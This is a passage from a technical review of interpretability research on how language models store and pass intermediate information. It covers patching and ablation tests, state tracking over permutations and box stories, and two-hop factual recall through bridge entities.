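The answer depended on the query, not the message. Restoring the original query brought back the model's original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, and installing the new query alone reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047. Both tests are needed because, if a change in the output required both a new message and a new query, restoring the old query would undo the change, but installing the new query alone would not produce it.

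A random change of the same size to the query left 93% to 97% of the transplant's effect in place, so restoration did not work merely by disturbing the query. In another control, when the installed query came from a donor in which a third person, Cara, had the object, the models gave the answer for Cara in 572 of 586 cases. In the version of AFGW that had learned to relay, restoring the query undid none of the changes, as expected for a message that already contains the answer.

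### Why ablation misses a replaceable state

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the problem with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the bottle breaks. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of the same structure in a tiny network. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. When the input is 1, setting either component to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other is still 1. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1. Inserting the value a component would have on another input can therefore reveal an influence that removing the component misses.

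The direction of the patch matters too. Setting A to 0 when the input is 1 is also a patch from another input, but it doesn't change the output. If the output instead required both components to be 1, only removing a value would have an effect. Mueller therefore recommends both removing values that are present and inserting values that are absent.

He and Wu built this kind of redundancy into two versions of AFGW. They added a second route between the two modules that read facts, and they switched the workspace off in half of the training examples so the model had to learn to work without it. The table shows how many of 512 questions each version answered correctly.

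| Intervention | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 364 | 363 |
| Workspace set to zero | 342 | 357 |
| Second route set to zero | 363 | 366 |
| Both set to zero | 120 | 147 |
| Workspace message taken from another input | 268 | 279 |
| Second-route message taken from another input | 240 | 304 |

Zeroing the workspace alone removed only 22 correct answers in one model and 6 in the other, and zeroing the second route alone removed almost none. Zeroing both removed more than 200 in each model. Someone who ablated only one route at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that the network needed neither.

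Transplanting the donor's message still showed that the models used the workspace. It moved 76 of 512 answers to the hybrid in the first model and 134 in the second, while random changes of the same size moved only 3 and 2. Most answers did not move to the hybrid, as would be expected if the second route still carried information about the original holder. Transplanting the messages from three rounds raised the counts to 158 and 211. The same transplant on the second route moved 171 and 123 answers, so the models used both routes.

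The type of ablation also made a large difference. Replacing the workspace message with one from another input eliminated 96 and 84 correct answers, many more than setting it to zero did. These models were exposed to a zeroed workspace throughout training and had learned to use the second route when it occurred. A message from another input gave no sign that the second route was needed, and it supplied misleading information. Most language models are not trained with zeroed states, so zeroing can exaggerate a state's importance in them, as it did with the nearly constant neurons in Qwen3-0.6B.

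The restore and install tests cannot identify which route carried the information. Both tests succeeded in 305 of the 309 cases that the donor's workspace message changed, but restoring the query also undid nearly all the changes that came through the second route. Both routes acted on the same query, so the tests show only where the receiver used the information.

It is less clear how often ordinary language models contain routes that can fully replace each other. Mueller notes that when several components push toward the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing one still has a measurable effect. Yavuz found some redundancy in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the middle item, two non-overlapping groups of neurons were each enough to do so. Either group can therefore change the answer, but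 the unpatched model may still rely on both. Self-repair can also hide a component's importance.

### From AFGW to ordinary language models

Variengien and Winsor (2025) had already used patches with three possible answers in ordinary transformers. In *Look Before You Leap*, they asked models questions about short stories, such as the name of the city or the main character. They then replaced the state at the last token with the state from a different story and question, the donor. In Pythia-2.8B, this had no effect before layer 13. At layers 15 and 16, the model gave the hybrid answer, which answers the donor's question using the original story. After layer 27, it gave the donor's own answer. They found a strong hybrid effect in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, across 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

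The same token can give all three outcomes, depending on the layer. Getting the donor's answer at a late layer shows only that the result had formed by then. The model may still have computed it from an intermediate value stored a few layers earlier.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a similar change in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters fill containers with different drinks. In one example, the original answer was "coffee" and the donor's was "tea". Patching the last token's state between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", the answer to neither question. "Beer" had the same position in the original story as "tea" had in the donor, so at those layers the state held a pointer to a place in the text. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea", because the model had already fetched the word.

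An intervention that separates three explanations may not separate a fourth. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". They designed patches so that a model would give a different answer depending on whether it found an item by its position, by the word paired with it, or by a direct pointer to it. But a model using the direct pointer would give the same answer as one that had copied a finished answer from the donor, so they needed a separate experiment to tell these two apart. The models also used a mix of methods. For the middle items in a list of 20, position accounted for only about 20% of gemma-2-2b-it's answers.

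He and Wu tested their own protocol on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at an interface they knew in advance. The model first answered a question about who owned something by writing a name. The next message listed a locker code for each name and asked for the code of the person just named. He and Wu replaced the layer-4 state at the written name with the state from a run in which the model had named a different owner. The model then gave the hybrid answer, the new owner's code in the original list, in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12.

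They then restored or installed the attention weights at the answer position in layers 20 to 27. Both tests succeeded in 70 of the 72 cases that the transplant had changed, compared with 2 of 72 for random weights of matching size. The transplant therefore acted mainly by changing which parts of the list the model attended to.

This is good evidence that the model used the name to search the list, but it is a weaker test than the one in AFGW. The list came after the name, so the state at the name could not already hold a locker code to relay, and the experiment mainly distinguished using the name from ignoring it. The name was also written out in the text, which made it easy to find. The model had other routes as well, since replacing the name's keys and values with averages in every layer lowered correct answers only from 100 to 69 of 128.

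In AFGW, He and Wu could list every path by which a message might reach the answer. A large pretrained model has too many paths to list, so a transplant at one place leaves other paths open. If the transplant produces the hybrid answer in some cases, the model used that state in at least those cases, even if other routes exist. If the answer does not change, the model may not have used the state, or another route may have outweighed it.

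A three-answer test would not work for Ana's country. Bill can be in the hospital in one text and in the kitchen in another, but the model's weights link Madrid to Spain in every text, so a donor text about Madrid can't produce a third answer.

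## When a situation changes step by step, does the model keep a running record?

Ana's country follows from a single sentence and stays the same throughout the story. Other texts describe things that keep changing, such as a chess game, a program that reassigns its variables, or a set of boxes that people fill and empty. To work out the final state, a model has to combine many steps.

A model can track a changing situation by updating a stored state at every step. It can also merge neighboring steps into larger ones and then merge those, in a tree, or wait until it reaches the question and then collect the relevant steps. Only step-by-step updating gives a running record, meaning a stored state that describes the current situation at every point in the text. The tree also stores intermediate results, but most of them describe the combined change from a group of steps rather than the situation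 itself.

### Eight moves in eight steps or three rounds

Suppose cups A, B and C stand in a row and someone rearranges them eight times. The third column of the table gives the order of the cups after each move. The last three columns show the moves combined into pairs, then into fours, then into a single rearrangement.

| Move | Instruction | Order after the move | Pairs | Fours | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
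| 1 | Swap 1st and 2nd | BAC | | | |
| 2 | Swap 2nd and 3rd | BCA | First to the end | | |
| 3 | Swap 1st and 2nd | CBA | | | |
| 4 | Last to the front | ACB | Swap 1st and 3rd | Swap 2nd and 3rd | |
| 5 | Swap 2nd and 3rd | ABC | | | |
| 6 | Swap 1st and 2nd | BAC | Last to the front | | |
| 7 | Swap 1st and 3rd | CAB | | | |
| 8 | Swap 2nd and 3rd | CBA | Last to the front | First to the end | Swap 1st and 3rd |

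Both methods end with CBA. Updating takes eight steps, because each step needs the order produced by the previous move. Merging takes three rounds, because the pairs in a round don't depend on each other and the network can work on them at the same time. Merging relies on rearrangements being associative, so the grouping doesn't matter as long as the moves stay in order.

Merging $T$ moves takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds, so 100 moves need seven. A 12-layer transformer that performs one round of merging per layer can follow 4,096 moves, compared with about 12 if each layer performs a single update.

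A half-finished tree does not contain the current order of the cups. After the second round, the entry for moves 5 to 8 is their combined effect, "first to the end", which is the same whatever order move 4 left behind. A probe for the order of the cups would fail on this entry, even though the network needs the entry.

### Shortcuts for finite-state tasks

Merging works for much more than cups. In a finite-state task, there is a fixed set of possible states, and the next state depends only on the current one and the next input:

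$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is the state after step $t$, $\sigma_t$ is the input at that step, and $\delta$ is the update rule. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer with on the order of $\log T$ layers can simulate $T$ steps of any such task. Each input defines a function from old states to new ones, and the network composes these functions instead of passing a state from step to step. The required width depends on the number of states but not on $T$.

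Some tasks need even fewer layers. Whether a light is on after many presses of a switch depends only on the number of presses, so one layer can count them with attention and take the remainder after dividing by 2. Tracking three cups as they are rearranged also needs only a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. A fixed number is probably not enough for five objects. Liu and colleagues showed that, with reasonable width and precision, it would be enough only if two classes of computation, TC⁰ and NC¹, were the same. TC⁰ covers what circuits of fixed depth can compute with gates that count their inputs, while NC¹ allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe the classes differ, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) still lists this difference as a conjecture.

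These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training did produce shallow solutions to a wide range of finite-state tasks, but these solutions often failed on longer sequences or on inputs drawn from a different distribution.

More recent experiments also count against the idea that a network needs a layer for every step. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained four-layer transformers to give the final state after 15 to 25 steps without writing the states in between. Training on final answers alone failed, so they began with written states and gradually deleted them. Many of the resulting networks got more than 95% of new problems right, and some runs succeeded with a single layer. When they compared networks with about the same number of parameters on a 25-step counting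 task, wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones, and networks with 25 layers, one for every step, did poorly. As in the earlier work, the shortcuts were fragile. Networks that still wrote out their states did much better on inputs drawn differently from those in training.

### Two algorithms for permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations (rearrangements) of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement. Most of the analysis used Pythia-160M, which has only 12 layers, so it cannot track 100 rearrangements by processing one per layer.

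To find out what the model did instead, Li and colleagues took pairs of sequences that differed only in the first move. They ran the model on one sequence and, in one layer at a time, replaced its states at every position up to a chosen point with those from the other sequence. The answer should change only if the replaced stretch includes the position that holds the effect of the first move at that layer. With step-by-step updating, this position advances by one per layer. In a tree over eight moves, it jumps from 1 to 2, then to 4, then to 8.

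The trained models matched the tree. In successive layers, Li and colleagues had to restore exponentially longer stretches to change the answer. Probes gave a compatible picture. Updating would make the same number of additional states readable in each layer, while merging would roughly double the number, and the probes' accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth. The study calls this method the associative algorithm. In its idealized form, the state at position $t$ and layer $l$ combines the last $2^l$ moves:

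$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1}$$

The product means doing the left-hand rearrangement and then the right-hand one. In the third round at move 8 of the cup example, the model reads the result for moves 1 to 4 from position 4 and combines it with the result for moves 5 to 8, which is already at position 8.

Other models used a variant called the parity-associative algorithm. Every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. Moving the last of three cups to the front takes two swaps, so it is even. Seven of the eight moves in the table are single swaps and one is this kind of rotation, so the total is odd. The final order must therefore be BAC, ACB or CBA, which are three of the six possible orders. A network can find the parity by counting the odd moves in any order, then use a tree to work out the rest.

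In models of this type, probes could detect the parity in early layers, well before the full order. With three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct order a probability of one third, as expected if it could detect only the parity. Some early attention heads attended almost exclusively to odd moves. The two clearest heads gave odd moves significantly more attention at 90% and 86% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with about 3% for the best head in a model without the parity step.

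Patching showed that the parity affected the answer separately from the rest. When both sequences ended with the same parity, the pattern looked like an ordinary tree. When the parities differed, restoring the early positions in layers above the first few recovered part of the right answer but left the parity wrong, because the last token had already received the parity of the altered sequence.

Li and colleagues caution that each algorithm would produce these patterns, but that the patterns don't prove that a model uses it, and that the real mechanism is probably messier. The patterns do rule out simpler explanations, and they are consistent with the models' errors. Accuracy fell steeply soon after sequences exceeded the training length. In the parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate on longer sequences than the full order did, while in the associative models both failed at the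 same length. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which algorithm a model learned, although a preliminary training task could also influence this.

The results were similar when the moves were English instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3". Tokens in the paired texts no longer lined up exactly, so the patching was less precise. Still, both a pretrained model and one trained from scratch showed the exponential pattern.

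These models store and use intermediate results, but they don't keep a running record as a scorekeeper would. They do compute the order after every move, because their training required them to output it. But under the associative algorithm, the model computes the order after move 8 using the result for the first four moves, rather than by updating the order after move 7. The order after move 7 serves only as the output at its own position.

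### Seven boxes and a late question

Training a model to report every state may encourage it to build those states. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied models without such training, using stories in plain English. Each story describes the objects in seven numbered boxes, then up to 12 changes, each of which puts a new object into a box, removes one, or moves one to another box. The model then has to complete a final phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

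The main model was CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B. CodeLlama did poorly on the full task, listing the exact contents of a non-empty box in only 2% to 29% of cases, depending on how many changes affected that box. On stories with a single change, the first object it named was right 91% of the time after an addition and 84% after a removal. Llama listed the exact contents in 26% to 56% of cases, and in 57% to 91% when the prompt began with two worked examples. The probes used prompts without examples, so their results may not describe how Llama works when it is most accurate.

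If CodeLlama kept a running record, it might be readable at the last token, "the". For each of the 100 possible objects, Tang and colleagues trained a "global" probe to predict which of the seven boxes held it, if any. For objects mentioned in the story, accuracy stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. "Local" probes, which predicted only whether an object was in the box being asked about, reached nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. The results for Llama followed the same pattern. A third set of probes identified with high accuracy which objects the story had mentioned. The last token therefore held information about all the objects, but apparently not sorted by box.

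The local figure overstates the probes' performance, because most mentioned objects are in some other box and a probe that always answered "no" would score far above 0.5. Recall, the share of the box's true contents that the probes found, and precision, the share of their "yes" answers that were right, are more informative. At the word "the", recall was 63% and precision 57%. At the box number in the question, two words earlier, they were 36% and 9%. CodeLlama therefore seems to assemble the box's contents at the very end of the question.

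The model could also spread a running record over the text, storing each box's latest contents where the story last changed them. Probes at the box numbers in those earlier phrases had 29% recall and 13% precision in CodeLlama, and 51% and 15% in Llama. This test has a weakness, because it used only the last layer, which later tokens cannot read. A useful record would have to exist in a lower layer, and a probe might not be able to read it from the last layer.

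The model could still apply the changes one at a time after the question arrives, in successive layers at the last token. If so, the box's earlier contents should become readable in lower layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues tested this on stories whose questions the models had answered correctly. Earlier and final contents became readable in about the same layers, with no consistent order, and they concluded that the models process the changes in parallel. But successive contents differ by only an object or two, so a probe trained on earlier contents can score well just by detecting the final ones, which makes a sequence harder to see.

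### How the models add and remove objects

Probes can say little about what the model does instead of keeping a record. For additions, Tang and colleagues used path patching to find the attention heads through which a new object reaches the answer. After "Put the watch into Box 1", these heads work in four stages:

1. In early layers, at the "1" of this phrase, heads read the phrase and note the watch's position in the text.
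2. In middle layers, at the "1" in the question, heads attend to the earlier "1" and pick up that position.
3. At the final "the", other middle-layer heads fetch the position from the question's "1".
4. In later layers, heads attend to the position and copy "watch" from it.

Information about the objects in the opening description reaches the answer through the same four stages. The two circuits share many heads in the last two stages but few in the first two. Heads from one circuit could still replace the first-stage heads of the other, so different heads perform the same function in that stage.

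To check that the middle layers carry a position, Tang and colleagues took the state at the last token from a story with different objects in a different arrangement and patched it into the original story. CodeLlama then named the object in the original story that was at the position of the other story's correct answer. The state therefore held a pointer to a place in the text, like the one Prakash and colleagues found in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. As the model reads, it does store the link each phrase makes between an object and a box. But it looks up these links when it gets the question, and the heads don't need an updated list of the box's contents.

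Removal works differently, because the phrase that first put the object in a box is still in the text. Adding "Remove the jar from Box 2" lowered the jar's rank relative to the other objects among CodeLlama's possible next words. Surprisingly, this also happened, though more weakly, when the question was about another box.

Tang and colleagues suspected that the model attaches a "removed" tag to the object. They trained probes to tell whether a given object was in a given box, had been removed from it, or had never been there. The probes succeeded at both the object's name and the box number in the removal phrase. The researchers then erased the directions that the probes used, one layer at a time. Erasing them at the object's name, in early layers, made CodeLlama name the removed object again. Erasing them at the box number did not change its answer. So the model used a tag attached to the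 object, regardless of the box, and did not use the information at the box number.

In the original stories, a tag without a box causes no errors because each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues wrote three new kinds of story, 300 of each, in which such a tag should cause errors. The failure rate in the table is the share of stories where the model wrongly treated the object as gone. The repair rate is the share of those failures fixed by erasing the tag at the best single layer.

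| Story | CodeLlama-13B: failed | CodeLlama-13B: repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: failed | Llama-3.1-70B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; the text removes it from Box 0; what is in Box 3? | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill; the text removes the one in Box 0; what is in Box 3? | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0; what is in Box 0? | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

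The story with two pills is the cleanest test. Removing a hat from a box that doesn't contain it is an odd instruction, and a person might also assume the writer meant the hat in Box 3. With two pills, the instruction is clear, and CodeLlama still lost the wrong pill more than half the time.

The peach story tests whether a model takes the order of events into account. Erasing the tag repaired only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, probably because the model also has to determine which instruction came last. Llama's 50% repair rate covers only about three stories, because it almost never failed. It must therefore have some way to take order into account that a tag on the object does not explain.

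### Are the failed probes enough?

The claim that these models keep no running record depends partly on probes that found little. CodeLlama may represent the location of every object in a form that standard probes miss, as with the copied digits in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*. Probes for whether the story mentions an object worked well at the same token, so the training procedure was not simply broken. But whether an object is mentioned is much easier to represent than which box it is currently in.

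The circuit evidence is stronger because it does not depend on a failure to find something. The heads that carry a new object to the answer pass along a pointer to the text, and the removal tag predicted errors in new stories. A model that kept an accurate list for each box should not lose the pill in Box 3. Erasing the tag restored the missing object in most of these errors, which connects them to the proposed mechanism.

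However, Tang and colleagues traced the addition heads and erased the tags mainly in stories with one change, where a running record would save the model little work. For longer chains, the evidence is mostly the probes and the peach story. It is fairly good evidence that CodeLlama collects the relevant phrases at the end, but weaker evidence that Llama does, since Llama handled the peach correctly. A more direct test would take a story with several changes, replace the states between two of them with states from another story, and check whether the final answer follows the replacement. The earlier phrases would have to stay readable, so that the model could use either them or the replacement record.

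### Why boxes differ from permutations

Tang and colleagues suggest that their models differ from the permutation models because the box stories name each object and its new place. After reading "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the model can locate the apple without knowing what happened before. In the permutation task, "Swap positions 2 and 3" gives only positions. Which objects are there depends on all the earlier moves, so a model that looked only at the latest instruction would learn almost nothing about the final order.

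The benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* makes a similar distinction. It sorts tasks into four levels, which correspond to ways of assigning variables in a program:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Set a value once | x is 4 and never changes |
| Overwrite a value | x becomes 4, later x becomes 2 |
| Change a value using itself | x becomes x + 5 |
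| Use another variable | x and y trade values |

The box stories belong roughly at the overwriting level, since each instruction directly states an object's new location. Permutations of five objects belong at the hardest level. Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the two easier levels, but on the two harder levels their accuracy fell as the sequences grew longer, to almost zero on the hardest problems. We would expect this pattern if the models look up the latest relevant statement, but the benchmark measured only their answers, so it cannot show how they reached them.

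Training may also explain the difference. Li and colleagues trained their models specifically for permutations and scored the order after every move, while CodeLlama and Llama had only their general training and were tested with one question at the end. The two studies differ in both task and training, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.

### When a narrower network does not forget

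A running record could save space, because a network could discard old details once it had updated its summary of the situation. An informal experiment tested a related idea by training toy transformers to predict sequences produced by hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unobserved states. To predict the next token, a network can use a belief state, an estimate of how likely each hidden state is given the tokens so far. The experimenter added a coin flip that affected the process for a time and then became irrelevant.

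The networks still held the result of the flip in their residual streams long after it had stopped mattering. Ablating it then did not change the accuracy of their predictions, while ablating it when it still mattered raised the error sharply. Narrowing the residual stream did not force the networks to drop the result, probably because the flip was still in the context and attention could derive the result again whenever there was room for it. The narrower networks lost some outdated flips, starting with the oldest, only when many of them had to share the space.

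The role of attention here is a conjecture that the experiment did not test directly. The experimenter proposes repeating the experiment with a state-space model, a type of network that cannot look back at earlier tokens and has to carry forward everything it will need.

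## In two-step factual questions, does the model store the middle fact?

Unlike the box stories, a two-step factual question doesn't contain everything the model needs to answer it. The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" names only a city, so the model has to get the state and its capital from its weights.

This task, known as two-hop recall, applies one function to the result of another:

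$$y = g(f(x))$$

Here $x$ is Dallas, $f$ gives the state that contains a city, and $g$ gives a state's capital. The bridge entity $f(x)$ is Texas, and the answer is Austin. A model that answers compositionally finds Texas and then looks up its capital, while one that answers directly goes from Dallas to Austin in one step, using an association it learned in training. Many texts mention both cities, so a model could learn to answer "Austin" whenever a question combines Dallas with a capital.

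If the model finds Texas, it could store Texas at the token "Dallas" or derive it at the last token. In both cases, replacing the model's representation of Texas with one of California at the right place should change the answer to Sacramento. A model that relies on a direct association between Dallas and Austin should still answer Austin.

### Two mechanisms in the same model

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found signs of both mechanisms in Llama 3 (3B). They gave the model ten input-output pairs followed by a new input. In one task the output was the Spanish translation of the input's antonym, and in another it was the birth year of a film's director. The prompts did not name the two steps, because naming them might have pushed the model toward composition.

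Depending on the task, the model failed 20% to 100% of the two-step questions for which it could answer each step separately. On a smaller set of tasks, this failure rate was 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 39% for the one with 405 billion, with no improvement from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Khandelwal and Pavlick studied the correct answers with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an intermediate state and ranks the words the model would predict if it stopped there. In the antonym task, the antonym usually ranked high before its translation did. In the film task, the birth year emerged without any visible trace of the director. In 82% of examples, the bridge entity either reached one of the top two ranks somewhere or never reached the top ten.

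The geometry of the model's word vectors predicted which pattern a task would show. A model has an embedding $e$ for each token it reads and an unembedding $u$ for each token it can output. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed vector $t$ that leads from every input to its answer:

$$u_{g(f(x))} \approx e_x + t$$

Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted $t$ on 100 examples and measured how closely it predicted the answers to the remaining ones. The better it fitted, the weaker the trace of the bridge entity. Across 12 tasks, the fit accounted for 65% of the variation in that trace ($r^2 = 0.65$). In four other models, it accounted for 61% to 75%. They suggest that a model answers directly when training has produced such a simple relation, and otherwise composes.

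This relationship is less certain than the figures suggest. Birth years probably have similar vectors, so a fixed shift could produce a vector close to all of them without identifying the right one. $r^2$ fell to 0.30 with a second decoding method. The fit for the second step alone, such as director to birth year, also predicted the trace fairly well (0.51), although it does not measure a direct link from film to year.

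There is better evidence that the model composes in the antonym task. Khandelwal and Pavlick took a state from a run that translated a word's antonym into German and patched it into a run that translated a different word's antonym into Spanish. The patch raised the score of the Spanish translation of the first word's antonym, which was not the answer to either prompt. This is a hybrid answer like those in He and Wu's experiments, so the patched state carried the antonym and the model then translated it into Spanish. In an arithmetic task, a similar patch mainly raised the score of the answer from the run that supplied the state, which suggests that the state already held the finished result.

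### Tests that exclude shortcuts

A correct answer shows composition only if the model could not have reached it by association. Researchers can discard questions whose first item and answer often appear together in training text, such as Dallas and Austin. They can also test incomplete versions of each question. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, removed either the first item or the first relation from each question, and kept the question only if the model then answered wrongly. This check would exclude the Dallas question if the model completed "the capital of Dallas is" with "Austin". It can still miss an association that only the full wording triggers.

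Kim and colleagues also kept only questions for which the model knew both facts separately. Llama 3.1 70B answered 3,538 of the remaining 10,059 English questions correctly (35%), and Qwen 2.5 72B answered 1,700 of 4,101 (41%).

A third precaution is to combine facts that are unlikely to occur together. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, but few texts connect Tesla with radon. Every type of question had many possible answers, so a model that always gave the most common one would score below 5%.

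The bridge entities in Greenblatt's questions were often numbers, which had been especially hard for earlier models. In 2024, the best models could combine two facts they knew in about 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. On Greenblatt's two-step questions, GPT-4 scored 9.7%, Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%. Gemini answered 34% of three-step questions correctly, while every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Gemini's reasoning mode cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated Gemini's score.

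The Claude and Gemini scores come from prompts in which the numbers 1 to 300 followed the question. Without this filler, Gemini scored 46% and Opus 17% on two-step questions. Filler gives a model more positions but no more layers, so the layer constraint still applies. The extra positions may let the model attempt a lookup several times in parallel, but the experiment measured only answers, so it did not test this.

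Smaller models can fail even when the prompt states all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences: three give birth years, three say that one person was born in the same year as another, and one asks a question. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text, answered the one-step version almost perfectly. On the two-step version, the best of them reached about 50%, where guessing gives 33%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of this advantage. Whether a model can combine facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models failed to combine two made-up facts learned by fine-tuning, but could combine one such fact with a natural one.

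### Texas at "Dallas" and at the last token

High scores on such tests indicate that a model finds the bridge entity, but they don't show where the model stores it. Two experiments from 2026 searched for the location by editing states at different tokens.

The first is a control experiment in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*. Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" for each of 1,038 cities in 25 countries. Replacing the whole state at the city's last token with that of a city in another country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of cases at layers 4 to 12. Using the state of a city in the same country left the answer unchanged 99% of the time.

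The study's clamp then replaced only the directions that distinguished the 25 countries, after removing the part that the city's name could explain. This changed the answer to the other capital in 79% of pairs, while clamping random directions never did. At the last token of the prompt, the country could be read with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on, but the same clamp there never changed the answer. Replacing the whole state at that token also had almost no effect through layer 20.

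The second experiment is by Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, who tested the Dallas question in Gemma-3-4B-it. They used the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-lens gives each word $w$ a direction $\hat d_w$ at each layer: the change to the state that, after passing through the remaining layers, raises the word's score most on average. To replace one word with another, they measured how much of the old word a state $h$ contained, $c = h\cdot \hat d_{\text{old}}$, and changed the state to

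$$h' = h - c\,\hat d_{\text{old}} + s\,|c|\,\hat d_{\text{new}}$$

With $s=4$, this removes the component for "Texas" and adds four times as much of "California". At "Dallas" in layer 21, the swap changed the model's answer from Austin (92% probability) to Sacramento (89%). Across 40 pairs of US questions, it produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, while random changes never did. Swapping the city instead, such as Dallas for Oakland, worked only 65% of the time, so later computation seems to depend more on the state than on the city's name.

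At the last token, swapping the state almost never produced the new capital. On the Dallas question, the paper's text says the answer became "California", while one of its diagrams shows that it stayed "Austin". If the model looks up the capital from the state at that token, it should have answered "Sacramento".

| | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers), countries | Gemma-3-4B-it (34 layers), US states |
|---|---|---|
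| Bridge entity at the city token | 94–96% readable from layer 8 | In the J-lens's top five words from about layer 7 |
| Effect of replacing it there | New capital in 79% of pairs | New capital in 92% of pairs |
| Bridge entity at the last token | 92–100% readable from layer 12 | In the J-lens's top five words from about layer 23 |
| Effect of replacing it there | New capital in 0% of pairs | New capital in at most 8% of pairs |
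| Where replacing the city's whole state stops working | Between layers 20 and 24 | Layer 25 |

In both models, the answer depended on a stored state at the city token, and a readable copy at the last token had little or no effect. The evidence about the last token is stronger in Qwen. Replacing the whole state at that token through layer 20 did not change the answer, so the answer did not depend on any encoding of the country there. In Gemma, replacing the whole last-token state had no effect up to layer 24 but changed the answer from layer 25 on. For those later layers, the only evidence that the copy of Texas is unused is the failed swap, but Zahedi and colleagues found on other tasks that J-lens directions steer the last token poorly until late layers.

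The Gemma experiment is better evidence about what the city token holds. In the Qwen experiment, every country had exactly one capital, so directions that distinguish countries also distinguish capitals, and the clamp could have transferred a finished answer. This is less likely in the Gemma experiment because the swap used directions for the words "Texas" and "California". A more direct test would patch in the state from a question with a different second step, such as the state at "Kyoto" from a question about the currency of the country where Kyoto is located. If the model then answered the capital question with "Tokyo", the state held Japan, whereas "yen" would mean it held a finished answer.

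### The heads that carry the bridge entity

A bridge entity stored at the city can affect the last token only through attention. Kim and colleagues searched for the responsible heads in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They estimated each head's importance $I$ in three situations: finding the bridge entity (first hop, FH), answering the full question (two hops, TH), and answering the second step with the bridge entity given (second hop, SH). Each head then received the score

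$$\text{BRS} = z(I_{\text{FH}}) + z(I_{\text{TH}}) - z(I_{\text{SH}})$$

where $z$ puts the three measures on a common scale. A head that passes on an inferred bridge entity should score high, because it is not needed when the prompt already names that entity. Kim and colleagues kept the heads that scored high in all five languages and whose ablation made the right answer less likely. This left 70 of Llama's 5,120 heads, mostly in layers 14 to 38 of 80, and 42 of Qwen's, mostly in layers 47 to 57. Each model also had separate sets of heads that mattered for particular languages, with 8 to 31 heads per language in Llama and 28 to 87 in Qwen.

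Replacing the outputs of the shared heads with their averages cut the typical probability of the right answer by a factor of about 2 to 8, depending on the model and language. Ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers reduced it by at most about 5%. Kim and colleagues also doubled the shared heads' output on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. This corrected 37% to 52% of Llama's errors and 12% to 35% of Qwen's, compared with averages of 10% and 5% for random heads. In the corrected cases, the models had the facts, and stronger output from these heads was enough to produce the answer.

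It is less certain that the shared heads carry the bridge entity itself. The two-hop term dominated the scores, so the method may also have selected heads that help with two-step questions in some other way. Only the language-specific heads had to pass a further test, in which the model named the bridge entity from an internal state. Even for those heads, the state came from the head's whole layer, so another component could have supplied the entity.

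*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each attention head in GPT-2 Large helped to restore the bridge entity and how much it helped to restore the final answer. Heads that mainly affected the bridge entity tended to sit in earlier layers than those that mainly affected the answer, as composition predicts, though many heads contributed to both.

### When Texas arrives too late

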